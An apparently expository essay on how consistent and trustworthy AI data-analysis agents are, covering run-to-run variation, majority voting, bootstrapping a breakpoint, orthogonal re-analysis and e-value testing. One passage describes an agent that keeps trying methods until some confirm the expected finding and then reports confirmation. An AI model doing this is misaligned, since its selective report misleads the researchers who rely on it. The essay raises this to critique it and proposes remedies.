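The agent chose a linear trend in all 158 runs, so the 95% interval for its rate of doing so starts at 0.98. Yet nearly two-thirds of the human teams chose something else. An analyst who saw only the AI runs would have had no sign that the choice was open to debate. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 analyzed the data in similar ways, so switching between these models would not have shown this either.

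Some of the gap may come from the setup. People who can plot the trades are more likely to notice extreme values than a model that has only a description of the file. The researchers also took the human choices from a survey of the teams, but had GPT-5.2 identify the AI choices from the code.

To estimate the change in clients' share of volume, 51% of the AI runs measured volume in euros and 49% in contracts, but nearly all put the change close to −3.7% a year. This agreement is more informative than most because it held across two different ways of measuring volume.

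At least a tenth of the AI runs reported that clients' use of market orders rose by 120% a year or more. This use is measured as a fraction of trades, which can't keep more than doubling every year, so these runs probably contain a mistake. Huang and colleagues also matched every run to the closest path in a standard list of choices and looked up the estimate for that path. These estimates barely varied, so the scatter in the runs' own results must have come from something the list doesn't record, such as a detail or an error in the code.

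### Measuring consistency in an agent's steps

A reader who wants to know whether two runs followed the same path needs a way to compare their steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose several measures, each running from 0 to 1. Their measure of outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs that succeed on task t. With five runs, a task scores 1 if they all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that always fails is thus perfectly consistent. For a data analysis, "succeeds" can be replaced by "supports the claim".

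The score is too high on average when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but its expected score over K runs is 1/K, or 0.2 for five runs, because some splits are uneven by chance.

The Princeton researchers compare the paths of two runs by how often each type of action occurs and, separately, by how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one sequence of actions into the other. They also measure how much cost and time vary. None of these measures would reveal that one run's regression dropped two patients and the other's kept them, because both runs would show the same action, running code.

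Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. The tasks were customer service and general assistance (web browsing, working with files and answering multi-step questions), not data analysis. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied more in the order they took them, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved a little while accuracy rose much faster.

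Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, a public table of results on the general-assistance tasks, shows that consistency and accuracy are only loosely related. Of the 12 agents listed, the one with the highest outcome consistency (0.72) answered only 20% of the questions correctly. Two other agents had the same consistency (0.70), but one answered 71.5% correctly and the other 34.7%.

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, test whether the written description of an analysis is enough to recreate it. One model writes a workflow and code. A second model sees only the workflow, writes its own code, and checks whether the result is the same. This differs from a rerun because the second model doesn't choose the method. If it can recreate each analysis but fresh runs disagree, the disagreement comes from the choice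 of method, not the coding.

On one set of difficult research questions, the second model could recreate up to 72% of the analyses by OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with 67% of those by human experts. The experts answered 67% of the questions correctly, while the language models answered 23 to 36% correctly. Analyses that the second model could recreate were more often right, so the check has some value, but an analysis that uses a wrong method can still pass if the method is clearly described. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

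### Results for newer models

Newer evidence is patchier, but runs still vary. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), whose agents include Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreement between repeated runs on unchanged data was only 47%. The study also altered the data to see how the answers responded, and found a consistency of 53%. Since runs disagreed even on unchanged data, the alterations don't explain all of the inconsistency.

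*Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) looked at an earlier stage, the research plan. Its agents wrote 30 plans from the same instructions for each of two experiments. The paper scored the overlap between pairs of plans from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For the candidate models the plans proposed to test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64 and 0.84 on the two experiments, and the more capable Claude Fable 5 scored 0.61 and 0.86. For the methods of analysis, Sonnet scored 0.58 and 0.66, and Fable scored 0.66 and 0.68. Fable was no more consistent than Sonnet in its candidate models and only somewhat more consistent in its methods.

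In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) gave GPT-4o each of 41 questions from university statistics courses 100 times. On some medium and hard questions, good and failed answers were almost evenly split, so a single run was close to a coin toss. Although the paper was published in November, OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so the result is a poor guide to current agents.

This delay is typical. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the models were a median of 474 days old when the results appeared online. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 hand-picked studies, of which 35 had tested at least one model family that already had a successor and only 3 had clearly updated their results. Neither paper measures how often a finding still holds for the successor, so anyone relying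 on an agreement rate should measure it again when the model changes.

### Taking the majority answer

One way to summarize several runs is to report the conclusion most of them reached. Robin, an AI discovery system that Ghareeb and colleagues described in May 2025, similarly combines several runs of its data-analysis agent into a consensus.

A majority vote works well against occasional mistakes. If each run has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. But if each run has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority is right 16% of the time. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the agent already has, and adding runs amplifies it further.

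When runs disagree, the longest one is not reliably the best. *BIABench* (2026) had agents analyze microscope images and ran each task three times. In 70 cases where the three runs disagreed, the longest run was the best in only 20, slightly fewer than expected from picking at random.

Cui and Alexander suggest combining runs when the aim is prediction, and showing the variation when the aim is to draw a conclusion from the data. Predictions can be checked against what happens, so researchers can test whether combining them helps. For a scientific claim, the disagreement between runs may be the most useful result.

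Suppose ten runs analyze the hospital file. Six exclude the two patients with extreme ferritin readings and get a p-value of 0.01, and four keep them and get 0.2. A majority vote would give the finding that ferritin is associated with slow recovery, with 60% agreement. Grouping the runs by analysis path before counting them shows that all six runs that excluded the two patients found the association, and none of the four that kept them did. The finding depends on whether those two patients are excluded, and the 6–4 split reflects only how often the agent excludes them.

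## Bootstrapping a breakpoint

A bootstrap estimates how much a finding could vary because of sampling luck, which rerunning an agent on the same data cannot do. The Kosmos breakpoint remained stable in a bootstrap, but how much that shows depends on what the agent resampled and how much of the analysis it repeated. Data with no breakpoint can also produce a stable estimate of one.

### Fitting a line with a kink

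One equation describes a two-segment line like the one Kosmos fitted:

y = b₀ + b₁x + d·max(0, x − c) + error

Here c is the breakpoint and d is the change in slope. The slope is b₁ below c, where the last term is zero, and b₁ + d above it. The segments meet at c, so the line bends but doesn't jump. Statisticians call this segmented regression or a regression kink model. In the Kosmos fit, d is 2.47 times b₁.

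If c were known, ordinary least squares would give the other coefficients. Because c is unknown, the usual method is to try many values, fit the rest of the model at each, and keep the value with the smallest sum of squared errors. *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold* (Hansen, 2015) used this method on 218 years of American data to test whether economic growth slows once government debt passes some threshold. It tried 601 thresholds between 10% and 70% of GDP, and the error was smallest at 43.8%. The limits kept at least 5% of the years on each side, because a segment with only a few points can take on a steep slope to fit them.

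### Testing for a break

The null hypothesis of "no break" is d = 0. When d is zero, the term containing c vanishes, so c can take any value without changing the line. Vito Muggeo, who wrote a widely used R package for these models, explained to a user in *Interpretation of davies.test() in segmented package* (2012) that testing whether the breakpoint equals zero is meaningless, and that equal slopes imply that no breakpoint exists. An ordinary test of d gives too small a p-value because it treats c as fixed in advance, although the fitting procedure has searched for the place where a kink most improves the fit.

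The debt example shows how much this can matter. Hansen compared the two models with the statistic

T = n(s²_line − s²_kink) / s²_kink

where n is the number of observations and each s² is a model's average squared error. T came to 5.66. For a threshold chosen in advance, that would mean a p-value of about 0.017. To allow for the search, Hansen generated data without a kink by multiplying each residual from the straight-line fit by a random number, then looked for the best kink in each simulated dataset. In 15% of the simulations, T was at least 5.66, so the p-value was 0.15. (The simulations also allow for noise that is larger in some years than in others.) This is not evidence for a straight line either. The test would have detected a change in slope of the estimated size only about 70% of the time.

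The Davies test makes a similar correction without simulation. According to R Documentation's *Testing for a change in the slope*, the software computes an ordinary test of d at several fixed positions, ten by default, takes the strongest result and raises its p-value. In large samples, the corrected p-value for a change in one direction is

p = Φ(−M) + V·exp(−M²/2) / √(8π)

where M is the largest test statistic, Φ(−M) is its uncorrected p-value, and V is the sum of the absolute changes in the statistic from each position to the next. If the statistic barely changes along the axis, the ten tests are almost the same test and the correction is small. With M = 2.4 and V = 1.5, the two-sided p-value rises from 0.016 to 0.05. The corrected value is an upper bound, so the test is slightly conservative. Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*,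 extended the method to linear models in which the amount of noise is unknown, and the R package uses that version for ordinary regressions with small samples.

Kosmos's Davies test therefore accounts for the search over breakpoint positions, but not for the search over pathways and proteins. It also assumes that errors are independent across pools, which is doubtful when several pools come from one brain. A low p-value is evidence against a straight line, but it doesn't show that the true shape has a kink.

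### The bootstrap, step by step

The Davies test gives no margin of error for the breakpoint's position. A basic bootstrap does:

1. Draw a sample of the same size from the data with replacement. Some observations will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Fit the segmented line to this sample, including the search over c.
3. Record c and d.
4. Repeat the first three steps a few thousand times.
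5. Sort the recorded values of c. The range that holds the middle 95% is the interval.

This is called a percentile interval. Other ways of turning the same resamples into an interval can perform very differently. Hansen simulated data modelled on the debt series, with a known threshold, and counted how often nominal 90% intervals contained that threshold. Percentile intervals did so 91 to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the change in slope. Another common version, which flips the percentiles around the original estimate, contained it 33 to 81% of the time. Intervals of the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors contained it 67 to 75% of the time.

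Hansen recommends test inversion, which contained the true threshold 87 to 91% of the time. It fixes c at each candidate value in turn and keeps every value at which the squared error is not much above the minimum, using a bootstrap to decide how much is too much. For the debt data, the interval ran from 31% to 70% of GDP, so its upper end was also the upper limit of the search. (These bootstraps kept the debt figures fixed and generated new growth figures from the residuals, because successive years are not independent.)

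An interval for the Kosmos breakpoint would have to lie entirely above 0.5 to support the argument that the matrix fails after tau accumulates. Mitchener and colleagues show the bootstrap as a density curve with the breakpoint marked on it, but they give no interval.

Even a narrow interval would not establish that the breakpoint exists. The fitting procedure returns a value of c for every resample, whatever the data look like. If the data from the 44 pools bend by chance, most resamples will bend in the same place. If the estimate of d is 2.4 standard errors from zero, about 99% of resamples will give a change of slope in the same direction, whether the original bend was real or accidental. The Davies test or a simulation like Hansen's can test whether there is a bend at all.

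### Resampling patients instead of pools

A basic bootstrap treats the units it resamples as independent draws from a population. The 44 pools are not independent, because Foiani and colleagues took two to four pools with tangles and two to four without from each man. Pools from the same man share his genes, age and medical history, and the way his tissue was preserved. The question is also about people with Alzheimer's disease in general, and the study sampled only ten such people.

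The remedy is to draw ten patients with replacement and include all of each patient's pools. Each patient is missing from a resample with probability (9/10)¹⁰, or about 35%, so a typical resample contains six or seven different patients. When the bootstrap draws pools instead, a patient with four pools is missing from only (40/44)⁴⁴ ≈ 1.5% of resamples.

Suppose one man's late pools are unusually low in matrix proteins and produce the bend by themselves. Resampling patients would reveal this, because about a third of the resamples would leave him out, and in those the bend would move or vanish. Nearly every resample of pools would include some of his, so resampling pools would mostly hide the problem.

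Resampling pools can make the interval too wide as well as too narrow. It could be too wide if the men differ only in their overall level of matrix proteins and each contributes pools from both ends of the pseudotime axis, because comparisons within each brain then cancel much of that difference. It will be too narrow if the men differ in where or how fast the matrix declines. Resampling patients allows for both kinds of difference.

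Ten patients is still a small sample, and resampling cannot add kinds of patient that the study never included. It also helps to leave out each patient in turn, refit the line and list the ten breakpoints. If nine are near 0.57 and one is at 0.4, the estimate depends heavily on the patient left out of that one fit. It is unclear from the description of the Kosmos bootstrap whether it resampled pools or patients.

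### Why a jump is harder than a kink

The bootstrap's reliability also depends on the kind of break. For a change of slope, Hansen showed that the estimates of c and the slopes follow a normal distribution in large samples, with errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Hansen had no formal proof that the bootstrap works for c, but saw no reason why it would fail.

The estimate of c is more precise when y jumps at c, with one average below it and another above. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as much data cuts it to a quarter instead of a half. But the estimate depends on the few observations closest to the jump. Resampling duplicates some of these and drops others, which changes the gaps between them in a way that a new sample would not.

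Seijo and Sen (2011), in *Change-point in stochastic design regression and the bootstrap*, simulated 1,000 datasets of each size from each of four models with a jump and computed nominal 95% intervals. The table shows how often the intervals contained the jump's true position, as a range across the four models.

| Method | 50 observations | 200 observations | 500 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample observations | 80–83% | 79–80% | 81% |
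| Resample residuals | 73–83% | 77–86% | 79–90% |
| Draw fewer than n observations (n^(4/5)) | 87–88% | 88–91% | 90–91% |
| Smoothed bootstrap | 93–96% | 94–95% | 95–96% |

Coverage for the basic bootstrap (the five steps above, with resampled observations) stayed near 80% however much data there was. Interval length alone doesn't explain the low coverage, because in one model with 50 observations the basic bootstrap's intervals were longer on average than the smoothed bootstrap's (1.14 against 0.94) and still missed the jump more often.

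The smoothed bootstrap avoids the problem by drawing new x values from a smooth estimate of their distribution, then adding resampled residuals to the fitted values. Drawing fewer observations also works in principle, but the intervals depend on how many the analyst chooses to draw.

Kosmos fitted a line that bends without jumping, so the basic bootstrap is a reasonable choice if that model is right. The problem is harder when an analyst doesn't know whether to expect a kink or a jump. For this case, *Robust inference for threshold regression models* (2019) recommends confidence intervals made by inverting a bootstrap test. *Minimax Risk in Estimating Kink Threshold and Testing* (2022) adds a test of whether the line is continuous at the threshold.

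### A kink, a straight line or a smooth curve

The same fitted kink can come from three different underlying shapes.

| True shape | Test of the straight line | Estimated breakpoint as the data grow |
|---|---|---|
| A kink | Rejects it | Settles at the kink |
| A straight line | Rejects it in at most about 5% of datasets | Does not settle anywhere |
| A smooth curve | Rejects it | Settles at the kink that best approximates the curve |

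The smooth curve causes the most trouble, because the test and the bootstrap both give the results that a real kink would give. One example is the parabola y = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The left and right halves mirror each other, so the best straight line is flat, at y = 1/3. The variance it leaves unexplained is the average of x⁴ minus (1/3)², which is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45.

Adding a kink at c means adding max(0, x − c) as a predictor. Part of this predictor is itself a straight line and contributes nothing new. The remainder has a variance of (1 − c²)³/48 and a covariance with x² of (1 − c²)²/24. The fraction of the leftover variation that the kink removes is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

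[(1 − c²)²/24]² / [(1 − c²)³/48 × 4/45] = (15/16)(1 − c²)

This is largest at c = 0, the midpoint, where the kink removes 15/16 (94%) of the variation. The fitted line is y = |x| − 1/6, a V whose slope changes from −1 to 1. A kink at 0.5 would remove only 70%.

If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the noise varies about as much as the curve itself. With 44 observations, the estimated change in slope would typically be about six standard errors from zero, so the Davies test would easily reject the straight line. In large samples, the standard error of the breakpoint is about 1.9/√n, or 0.06 for 1,000 observations and 0.02 for 10,000. A bootstrap would give a narrow interval around zero, and a fresh sample would give nearly the same breakpoint. But the parabola has no breakpoint at zero, because its slope changes at the same rate everywhere.

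The range of x determines the breakpoint's position. If x ran from −1 to 0.5, the best kink would be at −0.25, the new midpoint, while a real kink at zero would stay where it was. Refitting the model on part of the range is therefore an easy check, provided enough data remain on both sides of the breakpoint.

So a Davies test and a bootstrap, even together, can't rule out that the Kosmos breakpoint comes from a smooth curve, though none of this is evidence that it does.

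*Asymptotics for change-point models under varying degrees of mis-specification* (Song, Banerjee and Kosorok, 2014) studies the equivalent problem for jumps. When the true shape is a smooth curve, the estimated location of the jump settles at the best place to split the data in two, but its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times as much data. In the paper's simulations with a steep curve, the estimates behaved as if there were a jump until the sample was large enough to reveal the smoothness.

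### Comparing the kink with a smooth curve

The remedy is to include a smooth curve among the candidates. An analyst can fit a straight line, a kinked line and a parabola (or a more flexible smooth curve) to nine of the ten patients, predict the pools of the tenth, and repeat this until each patient has been the one left out. The shape with the smallest prediction error is the best supported. An information criterion does a similar job without setting data aside. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is

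BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

where RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of fitted coefficients. Lower is better. A parabola has three coefficients and a kinked line has four, counting c.

With 44 observations, the comparison may not identify the right shape. If the truth were the parabola above, with the same noise, the BIC would correctly favour the smooth curve by about 6 points on average. But if the truth were the V-shaped line y = |x|, the BIC would still favour the parabola by about 1 point, because the two shapes are so alike that the kink's improvement in fit is smaller than the penalty for its extra coefficient. With 300 observations, it would favour the true kink by about 11 points. (These figures ignore the small gains that each model makes by fitting noise.) With data this noisy, the right conclusion from 44 observations would be that the relationship bends but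 its exact shape is unknown.

Mitchener and colleagues compared the kinked line only with a straight one. Foiani and colleagues, who later looked for breakpoints in single neurons, also list no smooth curve among their options. A protein that levelled off gradually as tau increased could therefore be counted among their roughly 250 nonlinear proteins as having a breakpoint. They also found that neurons lie along a continuum of protein profiles rather than in separate groups. Individual proteins can still change abruptly along a continuum, but gradual change is plausible enough that the comparison should include a smooth curve.

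If a smooth curve fitted the matrix score as well as a line with a kink, the data would still support the claim that the decline accelerates, but not the claim about order. That claim depends on the matrix starting to fail at a particular point, shortly after tangles appear.

### Repeating the whole pipeline

A bootstrap that begins with the finished matrix score tests only the last step. Each resample reuses the same ten proteins, the decision to average them, the position of every pool in pseudotime, and the values the researchers filled in where the mass spectrometer had detected no protein. All of these came from the same ten men, and some would have been different with other men.

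A fuller bootstrap would repeat the earlier steps on each resample:

1. Draw ten patients with replacement, with all their pools.
2. Fill in the missing protein values again.
3. Recompute pseudotime, choosing the starting pool by the same rule.
4. Compare early with late pools, and record whether the extracellular matrix still stands out.
5. Find the ten matrix proteins that correlate most strongly with fibronectin in this resample, and average them.
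6. Fit the straight, kinked and smooth models, and record which fits best, along with c and d.

Besides an interval, the bootstrap shows how often each finding recurs across resamples. If the matrix stood out in 95% of resamples but the kinked line fit best in only 40%, the decline would be well supported but the breakpoint would not. Counting how often each protein made the list would show whether the choice of the original ten was stable.

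When a patient appears twice in a resample, the nearest neighbour of each of his pools is its own copy, which can distort the pseudotime ordering. One solution is to compute pseudotime from the distinct pools and give the duplicated pools extra weight when fitting the line. Another is to draw, say, seven of the ten patients without replacement, then rescale the intervals to account for the smaller sample.

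The other problem is that pseudotime has no natural unit, so 0.57 in one resample may not mean the same stage of disease as 0.57 in another. A better measure would be the gap, within each resample, between the breakpoint and the point where pools without tangles give way to pools with them. If the gap were negative in a large share of resamples, the data would not show which change came first.

Repeating the protein selection in each resample also doesn't remove the bias that selection creates, because the same patients are used to choose the proteins and compute the score. An analyst can partly solve this by choosing the proteins using the patients in the resample and computing the score in those left out, usually three or four men with about 15 pools. That is too few to locate a breakpoint, but averaging over many resamples would show whether the decline, and perhaps its acceleration, appears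 in men whose data weren't used to choose the proteins.

A script can repeat all of these steps because someone has already written them down. It cannot repeat the decisions to study the matrix and to look for a breakpoint, which Kosmos made after seeing the full dataset. Testing those would require replaying the agent itself on subsamples of the patients. (The method called Agentic Bootstrap does something else, since it resamples analyses and leaves the data as they are.)

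## Re-analysis by a different method

Bootstrapping the Kosmos breakpoint applies one method to many resamples, so a flaw in the method would affect all of them. An orthogonal re-analysis, which tests the same claim by a method with different assumptions and likely errors, might expose the flaw. But two analyses can look very different and still depend on the same mistake.

### When a second method is independent

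Philosophers of science call a result robust if scientists can obtain it in several different ways, whether or not they use the same data. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, shows that if each of m methods has a probability p of being misleading, and the methods fail independently, the probability that all of them mislead is pᵐ. Three independent methods that are each wrong 10% of the time would all be wrong 0.1% of the time.

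Wimsatt also describes a case in which the methods did not fail independently. Almost all of twelve mathematical models of group selection (natural selection acting on whole groups of organisms) implied that it rarely matters. The biologist Michael Wade then found that it had a powerful effect in laboratory populations of flour beetles. He re-examined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which weakened group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so Wimsatt attributes the errors to shared habits of simplification rather than prejudice. Analysis agents have such habits too. For example, GPT-5.2 fitted a linear trend in all 158 runs of the finance task.

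Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, a method that supports 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones has a ratio of 4. If it supports a claim that had a 20% chance of being true, that chance rises to 50%. If a second, equally good method also supports the claim, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the ratios multiply to 16 and the chance rises to 80%. If the second method always gives the same verdict as the first, the chance stays at 50%.

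Different methods can safely share an assumption only if it is well established, like the physics of light. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists used light and electron microscopes and several ways of preserving cells, and saw a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, with both kinds of microscope. Most biologists now think preparing the samples created it.

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober raised a more general objection in 1993. Richard Levins had proposed testing a result with several models that share a core assumption but simplify the world in different ways. Orzack and Sober replied that such models cannot be independent, because the shared core may produce the result in all of them.

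In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that a new method adds support for a claim when the claim predicts the same result again and a surviving rival explanation predicts a different one. He rejects independence as the standard because some of the best cases in science fail it. In 1827, for example, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. The unusual shape of that pollen might have caused the motion, so he tried other plants. Something alive in the grains might have caused it, so he tried powdered minerals. These experiments had almost everything in common, but each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open.

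The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing is similar. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarizes it, a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have detected a flaw if there were one.

These accounts suggest a working definition of independence for data analysis. A second method is independent of the first to the extent that the two share few doubtful inputs and assumptions, and that the second would probably not have supported the claim if the claim were false.

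Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account is harder to apply when only the models change. A real effect can explain why two models agree only if the models can detect it. Re-analysis of a single dataset falls between Brown's experiments and pure modelling, because the observations are real but only the analysis changes. If two methods both find a breakpoint, we still need to check whether either could have distinguished it from a smooth curve.

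### What a re-analysis can change

A re-analysis can change the code, the estimator (the procedure that turns data into an estimate), a derived variable such as the matrix score, or the type of measurement.

| Change | Example for the Kosmos breakpoint | Rival explanation it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Fit the two-segment line again with a new script | A programming mistake |
| Estimator | Fit a smooth curve as well | The data bend gradually, and the two-segment line turns this into a kink |
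| Derived variable | Average a standard list of matrix proteins, or order the pools by measured tau | The choice of ten proteins, or the spacing of pseudotime, creates the bend |
| Type of measurement | Stain the matrix proteins in tissue and measure them under a microscope | The mass spectrometer, or the values filled in for missing proteins, create the bend |

Changes lower in the table usually remove more of what the two analyses share. But a re-analysis rules out a rival explanation only if it changes what that explanation depends on. For example, if the original script was faulty, running new measurements through it would repeat the error.

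In a study of heart scarring, Kosmos and a group of researchers used different code to apply Mendelian randomization to the same data. This method treats inherited variants that raise or lower a protein as a natural experiment on that protein's effects. The two analyses agreed on 31 of 32 significant proteins, with a correlation of 0.999 between their estimated effects, and both ranked a protein called SOD2 first. A serious mistake in either script is therefore very unlikely. The agreement is much weaker evidence that SOD2 protects the heart, because a variant that affects the heart other than through SOD2 would bias both analyses equally.

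The sliding-window check on the breakpoint belongs in the second row. It changed the estimator but kept the protein score, the pseudotime and the samples, so it could have exposed a fault in fitting the two-segment line, such as a search that stopped at a poor solution. But both methods would tend to find a bend that arose by chance in the 44 pools, or one caused by the choice of proteins or the spacing of pseudotime.

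The check also has a weakness, because a correlation depends on the noise and the spacing of the pools as well as the slope. Suppose the score falls by one unit per unit of pseudotime, and pseudotime has a standard deviation of 0.15 within a window. With noise of 0.3, the correlation is −0.45. Halving the noise strengthens it to −0.71 without changing the slope. Spacing the pools more widely also strengthens it. A change in noise or spacing partway along the axis could therefore make a steady decline appear to have an inflection.

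A simulation would show how strongly the agreement between 0.5754 and 0.57 supports a real breakpoint. An analyst could generate thousands of datasets from a straight line, using the real pseudotime values and a realistic amount of noise, then apply both methods to each one. If the two estimates often fell within 0.01 of each other even though these datasets have no breakpoint, their agreement on the real data would be weak evidence that one exists.

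### Letting the agent choose the checks

According to Mitchener and colleagues' main text, the agent proposed both the bootstrap and the sliding window. It makes sense to let an agent propose methods, because it knows many statistical methods, including some that a biologist may never have used, and can try one in minutes. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that researchers have less excuse for leaving out serious attempts at refutation because agents make them so easy.

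Because an agent can easily run another analysis, it can also keep trying methods until some agree with the finding. Suppose an agent tries ten methods on a false claim, and each has a 20% chance of supporting it. If their errors are independent, at least two will support the claim 62% of the time, and the agent could then truthfully report that two further methods confirmed the finding. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an agent that knows the expected answer may treat a method that disagrees as unsuitable and move on.

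Switching methods after one fails can also be reasonable. In the heart study, Kosmos tried to check whether the same genetic variant affects both the protein and the scarring. The analysis failed, partly because the file stored many very small p-values as zero. Kosmos switched to another technique instead of fixing the first, and the new result supported the claim about SOD2. Because Mitchener and colleagues report the failure, readers can see that the first method failed for technical reasons and produced no evidence against the claim.

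The remedy is to write down the methods, and the results that would count against the claim, before running any analysis. For the breakpoint, the list might contain a comparison with a smooth curve, a score built from a standard list of matrix proteins, and an ordering by measured tau. The claim would fail if the smooth curve predicted left-out patients at least as well, or if the decline stopped accelerating under either the new score or the new ordering. The report would then give every result and mark those from methods the agent added later.

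Software can help keep this record. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which an agent gives each hypothesis a recorded status. By the end of a run, the status should be supported, refuted or dormant, and any hypothesis still marked as proposed or under test is visibly unfinished. More capable models were better at reaching a verdict on their hypotheses. An agent could record the status of each method in the same way.

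### Combining an agent's tests with e-values

A fixed list of tests prevents an agent from following up on what it learns. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that lets the agent choose each test based on earlier results while still limiting false positives.

One agent proposes a consequence of the hypothesis that a test could contradict. It sees the names and descriptions of the tables and columns, but none of the data. A language model then checks whether the proposed test is relevant, and a second agent writes the code, runs the test and returns a p-value. POPPER converts this p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The conversion is

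e = κ·p^(κ−1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, which matches the paper's worked example, this becomes e = 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5.

POPPER multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated rate of false positives. If the null hypothesis is true, the product also averages at most 1, so its chance of ever reaching 10 is at most 10%. This holds even if the system checks the product after every test and stops as soon as it is large enough. Ordinary p-values don't allow this kind of early stopping, and *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that combining them across sequential or dependent tests typically requires special corrections.

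In the worked example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The first test, on interactions between proteins, gave a p-value of 1 and an e-value of 0.5. The second, on gene activity across tissues, gave a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third returned no p-value, but the published final product implies that it halved the running product, as a p-value of 1 would. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave a p-value of 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.8, well above the threshold of 10. Unsuccessful tests still count in this calculation because they reduce the product.

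The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test is true as well.
- Each e-value is valid given everything the agents have already seen.
- The decision to stop depends only on the evidence collected so far.

This method can't be used to combine the two breakpoint analyses because they don't meet the second assumption. The Davies test's p-value of 0.017 corresponds to an e-value of 3.8. If a second analysis of the same pools also gave 0.017, multiplying the two e-values would give 14.7 and pass the threshold, even though the second analysis might only be detecting the same chance bend. The agent had also seen the claimed breakpoint before choosing its methods.

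Huang, Jin and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on hypotheses about which genes regulate the immune signalling proteins interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. To measure false positives, they shuffled the columns of the data so that no real associations remained. The tolerated false-positive rate was 10%. Each cell in the table gives the false-positive rate, then the share of true hypotheses accepted.

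| Method | Published hypotheses | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10%, 64% | 8%, 58% | 9%, 59% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13%, 61% | 34%, 90% | 30%, 72% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31%, 74% | 26%, 80% | 17%, 65% |
| One agent that reasons and writes code | 8%, 38% | 0%, 1% | 0%, 2% |

Most of these results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER's false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 task rose to 78%. POPPER's mathematics assumes valid p-values and relevant tests, which the weaker model did not reliably supply. The team found that the most common cause of POPPER's failures was a misinterpreted p-value (36%).

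Shuffling also removes the misleading associations in real data. For example, some genes have more recorded interactions of every kind because more people have studied them. Several tests could pick up that pattern and all support a false hypothesis, so the false-positive rate could be higher on real data.

*Sound Agentic Science* makes the related criticism that POPPER only re-analyses existing databases, and calls for agents to design new experiments that would distinguish a claim from rival claims. Among other successors, *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to verifiers, the models that judge agents' work. *Fisher-R1* (2026) trains an agent specifically for hypothesis testing and introduces a benchmark of 425 tasks on real scientific data, which scores both the p-value and the conclusion. In one of its examples, GPT-5.4 identified outliers in the data, which were a reason to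 use another method, but still ran a linear regression and reported a false discovery.

### When the second method is the one that fails

A second method can also wrongly count against a finding. Kosmos analysed neural wiring from eight datasets. When it rescaled measurements such as the length of each neuron's wiring, the distributions from different species fell onto almost the same curve. It then compared every pair of distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and concluded that they were not similar. Mitchener and colleagues say this conclusion was wrong, and the human study that first analysed the data supports the similarity.

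The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which show the share of observations at or below each value. Its null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical. At the 0.05 level, the gap must be about 19 percentage points to be significant with 100 neurons in each dataset, but only about 1.9 points with 10,000. Two distributions that look the same on a plot can therefore differ significantly if the datasets are large. The paper does not explain why the tests rejected similarity, but dataset size is a likely reason.

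If so, the test may have correctly shown that the distributions are not identical, but the claim was only that they are similar. A better check would be to set beforehand how large a difference matters scientifically, then estimate the difference and its margin of error.

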